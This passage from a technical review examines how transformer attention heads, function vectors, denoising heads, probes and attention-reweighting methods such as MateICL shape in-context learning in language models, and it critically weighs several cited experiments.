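The comparison is somewhat biased against the total share, because injection accuracy is the result at the best of many scaling factors. Suppose that the total falls from 0.94 to 0.77, the distribution stays the same and the other tokens contribute nothing. The function vector then keeps its direction but becomes 18 percent shorter, and multiplying it by 1.22 restores it. The search over factors could easily make up for such a loss. But when attention shifts from clear to ambiguous demonstrations, the vector changes direction, which no scaling factor can undo.

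A uniform change in the total therefore has almost no effect on injection accuracy, so the 13-point loss from corrupting the query must have another source. The preference for clear demonstrations may also have weakened a little, some heads may have lost more attention than others, or the heads may have picked up unhelpful information from other tokens. A lower total could do more harm when the model answers the original prompt, because the function vector is not rescaled there.

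The vector's direction can also change when attention moves between tokens within a demonstration. A demonstration such as "make: made" includes a tab and a line break, and Wang and colleagues add up the attention on all of its tokens. If a corrupted query vector moved attention from "made" to the line break after it, u_i would change, but the total and the clear demonstrations' part of it would stay the same.

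Injection accuracy also cannot show whether the model failed to read "take", so a direct test of Yuan and colleagues' claim would need to measure accuracy on the original prompt.

### Where the lost attention goes

Attention that leaves the demonstrations can go to the final separator or to a sink at the start of the text rather than to the query. In the task from the slides, the query's share was at most 0.06 with the original query vectors and at most 0.23 with the corrupted query.

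If all the attention the demonstrations lost went to the query, the query's share rose by 0.17 while injection accuracy fell by 13 points, the opposite of what dilution predicts. If that attention went to the sink instead, the query's share hardly changed. The query's share could have fallen only if attention also moved from the query to the sink or the separator, and then by at most 0.06.

Attention lost from the demonstrations could plausibly go to the start token, which acts as an attention sink. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which examines how models learn an off-by-one version of addition from examples, found that many of the heads involved attend to the start token, mostly at positions that do not matter for the task. A query vector from a corrupted prompt may match the demonstrations' keys less well, which would leave more attention for the sink.

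Gao and Gao found evidence that attention lost to a sink can affect the answer. In their "foo" and "bar" task, a direction in the residual stream at the last position indicates that some label in the prompt has occurred more than once. Without it, several of the heads that copy labels attend mostly to the sink. When Gao and Gao added this direction on prompts with no repeated label, the sink's logit fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching labels in three heads. The matching labels' advantage over the other labels grew by only 0.34 to 0.48, so the intervention changed the total attention to labels more than its distribution among them.

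In a follow-up, they disabled the heads that detect repeated labels and then added the direction. The odds of the correct label rose by a factor of 1.8, and one head's attention to the sink fell from 0.91 to 0.37. They then removed the direction from the inputs that twenty of the label-copying heads use to compute their query vectors, and left it in place everywhere else. The odds now rose by a factor of only 1.5, and the head's attention to the sink fell only to 0.51. Removing a random direction instead made no difference. On a logarithmic scale, only about a quarter of the effect on the answer therefore came through the query vectors of these twenty heads.

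In that experiment, the head started with less than a tenth of its attention outside the sink. The function-vector heads in the slides started with 0.94 of their attention on the demonstrations. A change in the total probably matters more when the total starts near zero than when it falls from 0.94 to 0.77.

Gao and Gao found that the total share hardly varied in ordinary prompts. The heads that most sharply pick out the matching labels put nearly the same attention on the sink whether the prompt had 12 or 18 demonstrations. One head put 0.18 of its attention on the matching labels when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine, so adding demonstrations divided an almost fixed amount of attention among more labels.

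Gao and Gao fitted a softmax formula with fixed logits to prompts with 12 demonstrations and used it to predict attention in prompts with 18. The formula overestimated the attention on matching labels in more than 90 percent of heads, with a median error of 0.15 in Qwen3-4B and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B. This goes against the assumption of fixed logits behind the simplest version of dilution.

### The capitalisation task

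Corrupting the demonstrations may have done more damage for a simpler reason. Corrupting the query replaces only one item, whereas corrupting the demonstrations replaces ten pairs of words and so may just add more noise to the recorded query vectors.

Wang and colleagues answer this objection with the capitalisation task, where the pattern reverses. In this task, "indigo: Indigo" is a clear demonstration and "Jupiter: Jupiter" is an ambiguous one. Corrupting the query disturbed the balance between clear and ambiguous demonstrations more than corrupting all the demonstrations did, and it also reduced accuracy more. This could not happen if the number of replaced tokens determined the damage.

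The exception is good evidence that token count is not a complete explanation. It is weaker evidence about the other tasks, where noise could still have added to the effect of the demonstrations' content. But in the task from the slides, corrupting the query reduced the total more than corrupting the demonstrations did, so replacing a single item was enough to change the query vectors substantially.

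The reversal on capitalisation also supports the distribution as the better predictor, because the larger loss of accuracy still went with the larger change in distribution. On most ambiguous tasks, corrupting the demonstrations changed the distribution more and lowered accuracy more than corrupting the query did. On capitalisation, corrupting the query had the larger effect on both.

Wang and colleagues infer that the query in this task carries information that separates clear demonstrations from ambiguous ones. They do not identify this information, but letter case is a likely candidate. A lowercase query looks more like "indigo" than "Jupiter", so a head that attended more to inputs similar to the query would also attend more to the clear demonstrations. In the past-tense task, the spelling of "take" does not make it more similar to verbs that change than to verbs that don't.

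Much of the theory of in-context learning assumes this kind of matching. In a standard model, one linear attention head learns a regression task from pairs (x_i, y_i) and predicts the output for a new input x as

ŷ = η Σ y_i (x_i·x)

where η is a constant. Each demonstration counts in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query, so a different query gives a different distribution of attention. Wang and colleagues point out that function-vector heads mostly behave differently, since they favour demonstrations that settle which rule applies. The capitalisation task is closer to the theory, as is the "foo" and "bar" task of Gao and Gao.

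### Demonstrations that follow other rules

If the demonstrations determine where the heads attend, the query vector at the last position might have to encode the rule they follow. Wang and colleagues explored this in gemma-2-2b by keeping the query and changing only the relation between the demonstrations' inputs and outputs. For past tense, the altered versions would look like this:

| Alteration | Example |
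|---|---|
| None | make: made |
| Input repeated | make: make |
| Output repeated | made: made |
| Order reversed | made: make |
| Wrong output of the right kind | make: swam |

They also paired the inputs of one task with the outputs of another, and used demonstrations from an entirely different task. As before, they recorded the query vectors at the last position and inserted them into a run on the original prompt.

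On most tasks and shot counts, several of the altered versions worked about as well as the original. Repeating the input, repeating the output or reversing the order often gave a similar distribution of attention and an injection accuracy within a few points of the original's, occasionally slightly higher. A query vector from a prompt full of lines like "make: make" could therefore still direct attention to the clear past-tense demonstrations in the original prompt. Such a vector probably doesn't encode the past-tense rule, because nothing in its own prompt indicates that rule.

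Wang and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations only need to bring the query vector into the right region, such as one associated with verbs. The keys of the clear demonstrations can then attract attention without a query vector that specifies the rule. This agrees with their finding that the keys produce some preference for clear demonstrations even when each demonstration is processed in isolation. It would also explain why demonstrations from an unrelated task do so much damage, since a list of countries and capitals puts the query vector in the wrong region.

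A forum post, *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, reports something similar for function vectors themselves. The vectors were extracted from Llama-3.2-3B for tasks that differed only in how far they shifted the input. They were reliably different from one another, but a single shared component made up 80 to 95 percent of them. Related tasks may therefore put a model in nearly the same state even when they require different answers.

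The altered demonstrations do little to settle the objection about token count. In an ambiguous past-tense prompt, most demonstrations are pairs such as "let: let", which stay the same when the input is repeated as the output or the two words are swapped. With seven such pairs among ten demonstrations, repeating the input changes only three outputs, whereas using demonstrations from an unrelated task replaces every word. Wang and colleagues describe this experiment as exploratory and ran it on only one model.

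### Mixed results on clear tasks

On tasks without ambiguous demonstrations, Wang and colleagues found no consistent pattern. For countries and capitals, corrupting the query reduced both injection accuracy and total attention on the demonstrations more reliably than corrupting the demonstrations did. For ordinary past tense, corrupting the demonstrations mattered more. The results for athletes' sports and for the countries of national parks varied between settings. In some configurations, neither corruption clearly lowered accuracy or total attention on the demonstrations.

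Redundancy could explain the configurations in which corruption had no effect. A country name as the query and a list of countries as demonstrations may each be enough to produce a suitable query vector, so if only one is corrupted, the other may still suffice. Corrupting both at once would test this.

The capitals task gives the strongest support for the total share, because the total and accuracy fell together there. Moving attention between demonstrations of the same rule changes ū very little, so the total is the main thing that can vary. But the scaling factor should largely compensate for a lower total on this task too. Accuracy may therefore have fallen because of a change that the total doesn't measure, such as a shift of attention from the capitals to the separators next to them.

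## What happens when information is removed or injected?

In the ambiguous tasks above, function-vector heads gave the query at most about 5 percent of their attention, but a model must read "take" to answer "took", so other heads must process the query. *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such heads and proposes that demonstrations work partly by removing information from the query's representation.

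Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model may answer "President" when the intended label is his gender, "Male". Cho and colleagues argue that, without demonstrations, the vector at the last position mixes information for many possible tasks, and the answer depends on which kind dominates. On their account, demonstrations that pair other names with "Male" or "Female" suppress the information for tasks other than naming gender.

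An answer counts as correct only if the exact label is the model's top choice among all tokens. On six classification datasets, Llama 3.2-1B averaged 1 percent without demonstrations and 71 percent with eight. An instruction that named the task and the labels raised the average only to 24 percent. Part of the gap between 1 and 71 percent arises because a prompt without demonstrations or instructions doesn't specify which labels to use.

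### A filter on the query's representation

To test whether removing information helps, Cho and colleagues inserted a filter into the residual stream at the last position of prompts without demonstrations. It replaces the vector h, which has 2048 entries in Llama 3.2-1B, with

h′ = (h W_enc + b) W_dec

W_enc compresses h to r numbers, b is a constant, and W_dec expands the result back to 2048 entries. After the filter, the last position can no longer attend to earlier tokens, so everything the model uses from the query must pass through those r numbers. Cho and colleagues trained the filter on 2,048 queries with their correct labels and left the model's weights unchanged.

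Filters that kept only 0.7 percent of the dimensions raised accuracy from near zero to a high level. On SST-2, which asks whether a phrase from a film review is positive or negative, even r = 2 improved accuracy substantially. The query's representation therefore contained the information needed to classify the phrase before the model processed any demonstrations, and that information occupied very few dimensions.

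It is less clear that removing the other information caused the improvement, because the filter can also add information. The term b W_dec is the same for every query, so it could act like an injected function vector. W_dec can also add directions that the query did not contain. Cho and colleagues showed this when they took a filter trained to produce "positive" and "negative" and retrained it to produce "A" and "B". Retraining only W_dec gave 84 percent accuracy, while retraining only W_enc gave 0 percent. Nothing in a film review suggests the answer "A", so W_dec must have supplied it.

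Filters also failed to help with countries and their capitals, where none did better than the unmodified model without demonstrations, but they did help with people and their professions. Cho and colleagues explain that many people share a profession, so the model can discard what distinguishes them, whereas it must keep a country's identity to name its capital. Verbs and their past tenses, such as "take" and "took", are also nearly one-to-one, so this explanation may not apply to them.

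### Eccentricity and covariance flux

Cho and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in the unmodified model. They collected the last-position vectors from 1,024 prompts with the same shot count and measured how the vectors varied. Eccentricity is the fraction of the total variance that lies along the direction of greatest variance:

eccentricity = λ_1 / Σ λ_i

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, largest first. Covariance flux is the variance that remains after the vectors pass through a filter with r = 8, divided by the variance before:

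flux = ‖Cov(H W_enc W_dec)‖ / ‖Cov(H)‖

Here H is the set of vectors and ‖·‖ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Eccentricity is meant to measure how much information the model removes, and flux is meant to measure whether it keeps the right information.

In the later layers of Llama 3.2-1B, eccentricity and flux generally rose with the number of demonstrations. Eccentricity reached about 60 percent. Flux rose along with accuracy, and both levelled off at the same number of demonstrations. On SST-2, eccentricity fell until four demonstrations, then rose. Without demonstrations, positive and negative phrases differed mainly along the direction with the third-largest variance. By four demonstrations, that direction had the largest variance.

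However, both measures are ratios, so they can rise even when no information is removed. Suppose the variance along three directions is 6, 3 and 1, which gives an eccentricity of 0.60. Halving the two smaller variances raises it to 0.75, but so does doubling only the largest. Demonstrations that strengthened the task-relevant information would look the same as demonstrations that removed everything else.

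The measures also did not track accuracy in two conditions. Instructions improved accuracy, but both measures stayed close to their values without demonstrations. When the correct label was missing from the demonstrations, eccentricity was higher than usual, although average accuracy fell from 71 to 15 percent.

### Denoising heads

To test for a causal effect, Cho and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the flux again. They call a head a denoising head if removing it lowers the flux noticeably. For the main test, they removed all heads whose individual removal had lowered the flux by more than 5 percent, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

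They expected these heads to matter most when the correct label is absent from the demonstrations, because heads that copy labels from the prompt can't supply it. The table shows average accuracy in percent with eight demonstrations.

| Model | Correct label | Intact | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | Present | 73.4 | 56.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Absent | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
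| Llama 3-8B | Present | 80.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3-8B | Absent | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Present | 76.4 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Absent | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | Present | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | Absent | 48.7 | 37.5 | 46.3 |

In Llama 3.2-1B, removing the denoising heads lowered accuracy by 17 points when the label was present and by 13 when it was absent, but those 13 points were nearly all the accuracy the model had without the label. The losses in the other models may be underestimates, since Cho and colleagues searched only some of those models' layers.

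The averages for absent labels in Llama 3.2-1B come almost entirely from three datasets. Accuracy fell from 45 to 1 percent on one set of film reviews, from 24 to 0 on news topics and from 15 to 5 on SST-2. On the other three datasets it started below 3 percent. In one exception, Qwen2.5-3B Instruct's accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences rose from 15 to 30 percent without its denoising heads.

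The ablation is good evidence that these heads matter, but weaker evidence that they work by removing information. Cho and colleagues chose the heads using the flux, which depends on a filter trained to produce correct answers. Removing a head could therefore lower the flux whether the head adds useful information or suppresses irrelevant information.

### Where the denoising heads attend

Cho and colleagues plotted the attention of three denoising heads in layer 9 of Llama 3.2-1B, using a prompt with eight demonstrations and the query "likable story". They describe head 15 as attending almost only to the query from the last position, apart from the attention sink. In further examples, its attention concentrated on the words that express sentiment.

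They measured the attention of these heads but did not calculate the query's share across all denoising heads. The claim that the whole group attends mainly to the query is an inference from a few attention maps. They also measured every head's total attention to the demonstrations' labels and found that the heads with the most were rarely denoising heads. This distinguishes denoising heads from heads that copy labels, but a head that ignores the labels could still attend to other parts of the demonstrations.

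Their description of head 15 also leaves out the attention sink, and leaving it out can make a small share look large. But a few heads could give the query most of their attention, and be indispensable, while barely affecting the average. Llama 3.2-1B has 512 heads. Suppose that ten of them give the query 0.60 of their attention and the other 502 give it 0.02. The average share is then 0.031. If a longer prompt halves the share in the 502 heads, the average falls by almost a third, to 0.022, even though the share in the other ten hasn't changed. The decline that Yuan and colleagues measured in LongChat was also in an average, so it could have happened in the same way.

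### Changing the task at one position or at many

Cho and colleagues' filter acts at one position. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested whether changing the activations at one position can make a model switch tasks. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, prompts with five demonstrations, and eight tasks such as writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters and doubling a number. For each task, they averaged the residual stream at a given position over ten prompts, then inserted this average into a prompt for a different task. For example, if the demonstrations show words being repeated and the inserted activations come from the capitals task, the intervention succeeds when the model responds to "cat" with "CAT" instead of "cat cat".

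Cheng and Zhang tried to switch a model's task from repeating a word to writing it in capitals by replacing its activations. Replacing the activation at the last token of the demonstrations never changed the task, whichever of the 28 layers they chose, and neither did replacing it at the first token of the query. But replacing the activations at many positions in layer 8 often changed it.

| Positions replaced | Success rate |
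|---|---|
| All demonstration tokens | 96% |
| All output tokens | 94% |
| All input tokens | 0% |
| Last demonstration only | 0% |

Replacing output tokens rarely worked unless nearly all of them were replaced together. Averaged over three pairs of tasks, replacing seven of about 19 output tokens worked 1 percent of the time, replacing ten worked 10 percent, and replacing all of them worked 90 percent. Success also varied by layer. Replacing all demonstration tokens worked 15 percent of the time at layer 4 and 30 percent at layer 12, perhaps because information about the original task had already reached later positions by layer 12.

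The same switch worked in 90 percent of trials in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 60 percent in Llama-3.2-1B and 40 percent in Gemma-2-2B, with only ten trials per model. Most other switches failed. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7 percent over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, although the results they list for individual pairs average 12 percent. Only seven pairs reached 50 percent. Inserting the capitals task into a prompt about doubling numbers succeeded every time, but "5" in capitals is still "5", so a model that just copied the query would also have counted as a success.

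Cheng and Zhang conclude that the task is distributed over the outputs of the demonstrations. Their title is broader than the evidence supports, because they did not test the final position of the prompt on its own. Earlier, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a single vector from that position could often replace the demonstrations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which injecting such a vector made a model mostly perform the vector's task, even though the demonstrations showed a different one. Using vectors at several positions improved accuracy only modestly.

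These results are compatible if information about the task is spread over many demonstrations in the early layers and collected at the last position in later layers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this, in which the task was to continue an abstract pattern of the form ABA. With one demonstration, accuracy was 17 percent. Inserting activations from a ten-demonstration prompt into the heads that retrieve the answer raised accuracy to 67 percent. Inserting them into the heads of the earlier stages as well, some of them at other positions, raised it to 88 percent.

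Cheng and Zhang also added strong random noise to individual positions. Noise at the last token of the demonstrations had no effect in any layer. At the first token of the query, it reduced accuracy by 53 to 100 percent in layers 0 to 14, but by at most 7 percent from layer 16 onward. The early losses are unsurprising because the first token is often most or all of the word the model has to process. The small later losses are more informative. By layer 16, other positions have probably copied the relevant information from the query, so the model no longer depends on this token. An average of attention over all 28 layers would still include the 12 layers from 16 onward.

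Cheng and Zhang also report attention weights, but they measured them from the first token of the query. In layer 8, that token gave 0.42 of its attention to the query itself and 0.38 to the demonstrations' outputs, averaged over the heads. These figures therefore don't measure how much attention the last position gives to the query.

### Hiding parts of the demonstrations

In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided the non-label tokens in the demonstrations of classification prompts into three kinds. In a prompt about news topics, the content tokens are the informative words of the articles, the stopwords are punctuation and common words such as conjunctions, and the template tokens are the repeated "Article:" and "Answer:" and their line breaks.

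Bai and colleagues let the model process the whole prompt normally, then prevented the test example (the query and its template) from attending to one kind of token in the demonstrations. The test example could always attend to the instruction and the demonstrations' labels. The table shows average accuracy with four demonstrations and how many points it fell when they hid each kind of token.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Content | Stopwords | Template |
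|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | −0.9 | −9.9 | −23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6% | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2% | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | −1.5 | −4.3 | −32.7 |

Content tokens greatly outnumber the others, but hiding them made little difference. Hiding the template tokens hurt performance the most in all five models. Gemma 3 4B, a newer model, was much less sensitive, averaging 81 percent with the template tokens hidden and 86 percent with either of the other kinds hidden.

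The articles' words still mattered because the template tokens had already absorbed information from them. When Bai and colleagues deleted the content tokens from the prompt, the template tokens could not absorb that information, and Llama 7B's accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 73 percent when the content was only hidden. Three other Llama models lost between 5 and 13 points more from deletion than from hiding.

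A researcher who added up attention by token type would therefore credit the word "Answer" and its colon with information that came from the article. The same could happen with the query if an early head copies "take" to the final colon. Bai and colleagues hid only parts of the demonstrations, so their results don't show how much a model relies on such copying for the query.

### Information that a probe can read

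Researchers often look for information in a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the model's activations. In Cheng and Zhang's experiments, a probe at the last token of the demonstrations identified with 100 percent accuracy, from layer 4 on, which of the eight tasks the prompt showed. But setting that token's activation to zero in layer 14 did not lower the model's accuracy.

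The model may still use the information. Every demonstration carries it, so the model can do without one copy, but replacing all the copies changed the task. The probe may also have relied partly on superficial cues. It was already 75 percent accurate in layer 0, where it could distinguish a word in capitals from a number without any information about the task.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, more cleanly separated what a probe can decode from what the model uses. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, to close nested brackets in the right order. In the harder versions of the task, a probe's predictions of nesting depth at each point had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions the probe used had no effect on the transformers' accuracy. Blocking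 attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random connection.

Removing depth from the residual stream did not lower accuracy, but further interventions on the keys and query vectors indicated that depth helps determine where the second layer attends.

Information can also affect a model's output when a probe reads it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, the positions showing the objects influenced the count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to read but had no influence on the output.

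A similar gap appears in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into separate features of the model's activations. Removing features chosen partly by their activation statistics changed the model's behaviour 17.6 percent of the time. Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction changed it only about a third as often.

A probe alone therefore cannot establish Yuan and colleagues' claim that a model understands the query less well in a long prompt. The probe might still identify "take" at the last position when the model fails to use it, or miss the verb when the model uses it in a form the probe cannot read.

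### Do interventions push the model into unusual states?

All these experiments put a model into states it might never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions produce activations outside the model's normal range. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, so that an intervention gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

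In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily an intervention can change a model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They gave four language models hidden pathways designed never to activate on ordinary test prompts, then trained interventions to make the models switch between "he" and "she". When the hidden pathway involved abnormal activity in individual units, 81 to 100 percent of the successful interventions relied mainly on it.

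Standard interventions rarely showed this problem in models without added pathways. At most 0.8 percent of their successes depended on abnormal activity in individual units, whether Liu and Chen copied activations between runs or trained the intervention. However, checking for abnormal activity caught at most 2.6 percent of cases when they tested it on added pathways that kept every unit within its normal range.

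The objection is most serious for Cho and colleagues' filter, which they trained to produce the right labels. With r = 8 it has more than 32,000 adjustable weights, so it may produce those labels in a way the model never does. Eccentricity is less vulnerable because it describes activations from unmodified runs, and so are the head ablations because they do not insert the filter into the model. Setting heads to zero is itself unnatural, but in every model, removing the denoising heads did more damage than removing random heads. However, the random heads matched the denoising heads only in number and layer, and may have had smaller outputs to begin with.

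Bai and colleagues' results suggest that masking did more than remove information. On news topics, Llama 2 7B scored 85 percent with nothing hidden and 50 percent without demonstrations, but only 1 percent when it could not attend to the template tokens. Losing information from the demonstrations should not, by itself, have made the model do worse than it did without them. Either the remaining tokens misled the model or the masking disturbed it in some other way. The small effect of hiding content tokens is easier to interpret, because doing so hid far more of the prompt and left accuracy almost unchanged.

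Cheng and Zhang's controls make it unlikely that general disruption caused the successful task switches. Activations from random sources and noise of the same size never produced the new task. For the best pair, the correct activations produced it in 95 percent of trials when placed in the right positions, but in only 55 percent when the positions were shuffled. Disruption is an even less likely explanation for the failures at single positions, because the models still performed the original task with at least 93 percent accuracy.

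*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how Gemma 3 expresses confidence in its answers, uses a more direct check. It measured how far each intervention moved the activations at an important position and at the position right after it. The shifts were similar in size but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so their size could not explain the result. A comparable test for denoising heads would remove other heads whose absence changes the residual stream by the same amount.

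## Does moving attention change accuracy?

Changing attention weights directly can separate the query's share of attention from the length and content of the prompt. FocusICL raised that share by dividing the demonstrations into batches, which also had other effects. MateICL, a method by Ahmed and colleagues, divides the demonstrations too, but then multiplies the attention weights on the query tokens by an explicit factor. Varying only that factor is the most direct test so far of the claim that accuracy falls because the query loses attention.

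### Multiplying the query's weights

MateICL splits the demonstrations into W windows, each filled to the model's normal capacity. The model processes every window separately, as if it came directly before the query, and the query can attend to all of them. Each attention layer then multiplies the weights on the query tokens by b and rescales all weights to sum to one. A query share of s becomes

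s′ = b·s / (b·s + 1 − s)

which is the same as adding ln b to the query tokens' logits. The factor grows with the number of windows:

b = ⌊W/3⌋ + 2 if W > 3, and b = 2 otherwise

With nine windows, b is 5, which raises a share from 0.01 to 0.05, from 0.10 to 0.36, or from 0.50 to 0.83. Within one layer, the relative weights among the demonstrations stay the same, which a clean test requires. But the factor acts in every layer, so it also changes the values and query vectors that later layers compute.

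The main baseline, parallel context windows, uses the same windows without the factor. The table compares the two for LLaMA-7B on TREC, where the model sorts questions into six types. Ahmed and colleagues measured the accuracies over 30 random sets of demonstrations. The shares are calculated assuming equal logits.

| Windows | Demonstrations | b | Query's share without b | Query's share with b | Accuracy without b | Accuracy with b |
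|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | – | 1.4% | – | 83.4% | – |
| 3 | 207 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 81.1% | 88.3% |
| 6 | 414 | 4 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 55.1% | 90.6% |
| 9 | 621 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 41.2% | 90.7% |

TREC is the most extreme case. Over seven classification tasks, LLaMA-7B averaged 79.7 percent with one window. With nine windows, it averaged 64.6 percent without the factor and 83.0 percent with it. On seven completion tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story, the average was 71.5 percent with one window and 66.5 percent with six. Adding the factor brought the six-window average back to 71.5 percent, so the factor prevented a loss but the extra demonstrations did not improve accuracy.

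The best control is a sweep that varied the factor b from 1 to 7 while keeping the number of windows at six or nine. The demonstrations, windows and positions did not change, so the sweep isolates the effect of reweighting. Accuracy was lowest at b = 1, highest between 3 and 5, and slightly lower at larger values. In a similar comparison on newer models, with windows of 4,096 tokens, the factor helped some models much less than others. On the classification tasks, it raised average accuracy from 78.8 to 86.8 percent in LongChat-7B, but only from 84.9 to 86.3 in Llama-3-8B and from 86.0 to 86.3 in Qwen2-7B.

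Multiplying the query's weights was not a new idea. Hao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Prompting*, divided demonstrations into M groups and multiplied the query's weights by M, because they expected the query to neglect itself otherwise. At fixed logits and with equal groups, this restores exactly the share that the query would have with a single group:

M·E_Q / (M·E_Q + M·E_D) = E_Q / (E_Q + E_D)

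where E_D is the sum of the exponentials for one group. MateICL's factor is smaller than the number of windows from three windows upward, so it restores only part of the share. Yet it did better. In BLOOM-7B1, its lead on classification was 2.3 points with 3 windows, 2.5 with 9 and 2.7 with 18. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a factor equal to W makes the model focus too much on the query. That would predict a growing lead, since the two factors are 2 and 3 with 3 windows but 8 and 18 with 18 windows. The nearly constant lead suggests that most of it comes from some other difference between the methods.

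### Damage from splitting the prompt

In *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the demonstrations fixed and varied only the number of separately processed pieces in the prompt. They measured the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on five classification tasks. The results support a causal effect of attention entropy in split prompts. They are weaker evidence about ordinary long prompts, because splitting itself harms performance.

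| Pieces | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2 | 66.0 | 72.2 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 57.2 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 29.2 | 44.4 | 60.2 |
| 16 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 46.4 |

Accuracy fell in every column as the number of pieces grew, although the same number of tokens competed with the query for attention. It rose in every row with more demonstrations. With eight pieces, it doubled between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, even though about four times as many tokens competed with the query. The collapse of parallel context windows on TREC may therefore have more to do with the number of windows than with the number of demonstrations.

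Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to attention sinks. The first token of each piece becomes a sink, so the query has many sinks to attend to at once, which never happened in training. The query's attention also becomes more spread out. When they started every piece with the same short text, which served as a shared sink, attention became more concentrated and accuracy recovered somewhat. The content of that text hardly mattered, and in preliminary tests even line breaks worked.

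MateICL's factor could help in the same way, because raising the query's weights reduces attention to the extra sinks as well as to the demonstrations. If so, the model benefits from attending less to the sinks, and not necessarily from attending more to the query. Testing different values of b with a shared opening text would help distinguish these explanations. So would more detailed attention measurements, since Ahmed and colleagues show attention weights for only one dataset.

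### Biasing attention towards function words

Dangal and Shakya changed attention in ordinary, unsplit text, but towards a different target. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation act as relays that collect nearby information and pass it on over longer distances. Their method, relay-aware attention, adds a constant δ to the logit of every such token, in all layers and heads:

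a_j ∝ exp(q·k_j / √d + B_j), where B_j = δ for function tokens and 0 for all others

The largest δ tested was 2, which reportedly raised attention to function tokens by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.0 points, but this result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by 2.8 points at a distance of 15 tokens and got worse by 1.5 points at 40, and its gains and losses roughly cancelled out over all distances.

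The null results are weaker evidence because it is unclear how much attention moved. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift only five tokens back, so a sink could have absorbed the bias at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens where they found no benefit. The reported shift is also smaller than expected. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 before normalisation. If function tokens held 30 percent of a head's attention, each should end up with about 2.5 times its original weight, but the reported figure is 1.2 times. The check may have averaged over all tokens at that distance, since its starting values of 0.0113 for OPT-1.3B and 0.0112 for Llama-3.2-1B nearly match the averages for all tokens, 0.0113 and 0.0110. In that case, the true shift towards function words was larger than reported.

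It is also unclear what the outcome measures. Dangal and Shakya call it behavioural but report it as a change in "degradation", and their only formula for percentage degradation measures how attention declines with distance. The text came from Wikipedia and contained no demonstrations or query, so the experiment did not test in-context learning. Its more general finding is that uniformly shifting attention towards a plausible class of tokens did not reliably help.

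A second experiment compared attention with recall. The models read four invented facts, separated by filler, and had to rank the right name above the other three. As the distance to the right fact grew from 10 to 80 tokens, the success rate rose from 36.0 to 84.0 percent in OPT-1.3B and from 35.5 to 58.5 percent in Llama-3.2-1B, while average attention at those distances fell steeply. The spacing between the facts also increased, which may have made them easier to tell apart. OPT-1.3B had better recall and a smaller decline in attention, so the difference between the models fits what one would predict from attention. Dangal and Shakya say this difference runs against that prediction, and they give it more weight than the rise in success with distance.

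They also found that inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random content words. At a distance of 80 tokens, GPT-2's probability for the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and 0.029 with random words. They suggest that a new comma gives the model another position at which to process context, whereas a bias only redirects attention to information already there. However, the random words went into random positions, so position could account for some of the difference.

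### Knowledge that takes attention from demonstrations

Retrieved facts take attention from demonstrations, much as extra demonstrations take it from the query. In *The Structural Attention Tax*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) added three knowledge-graph facts, each a triple such as "lygodium IsA fern genus", to prompts with three demonstrations. They argue that the triple format attracts attention whether or not the facts are relevant, and they call the attention lost to it a structural attention tax.

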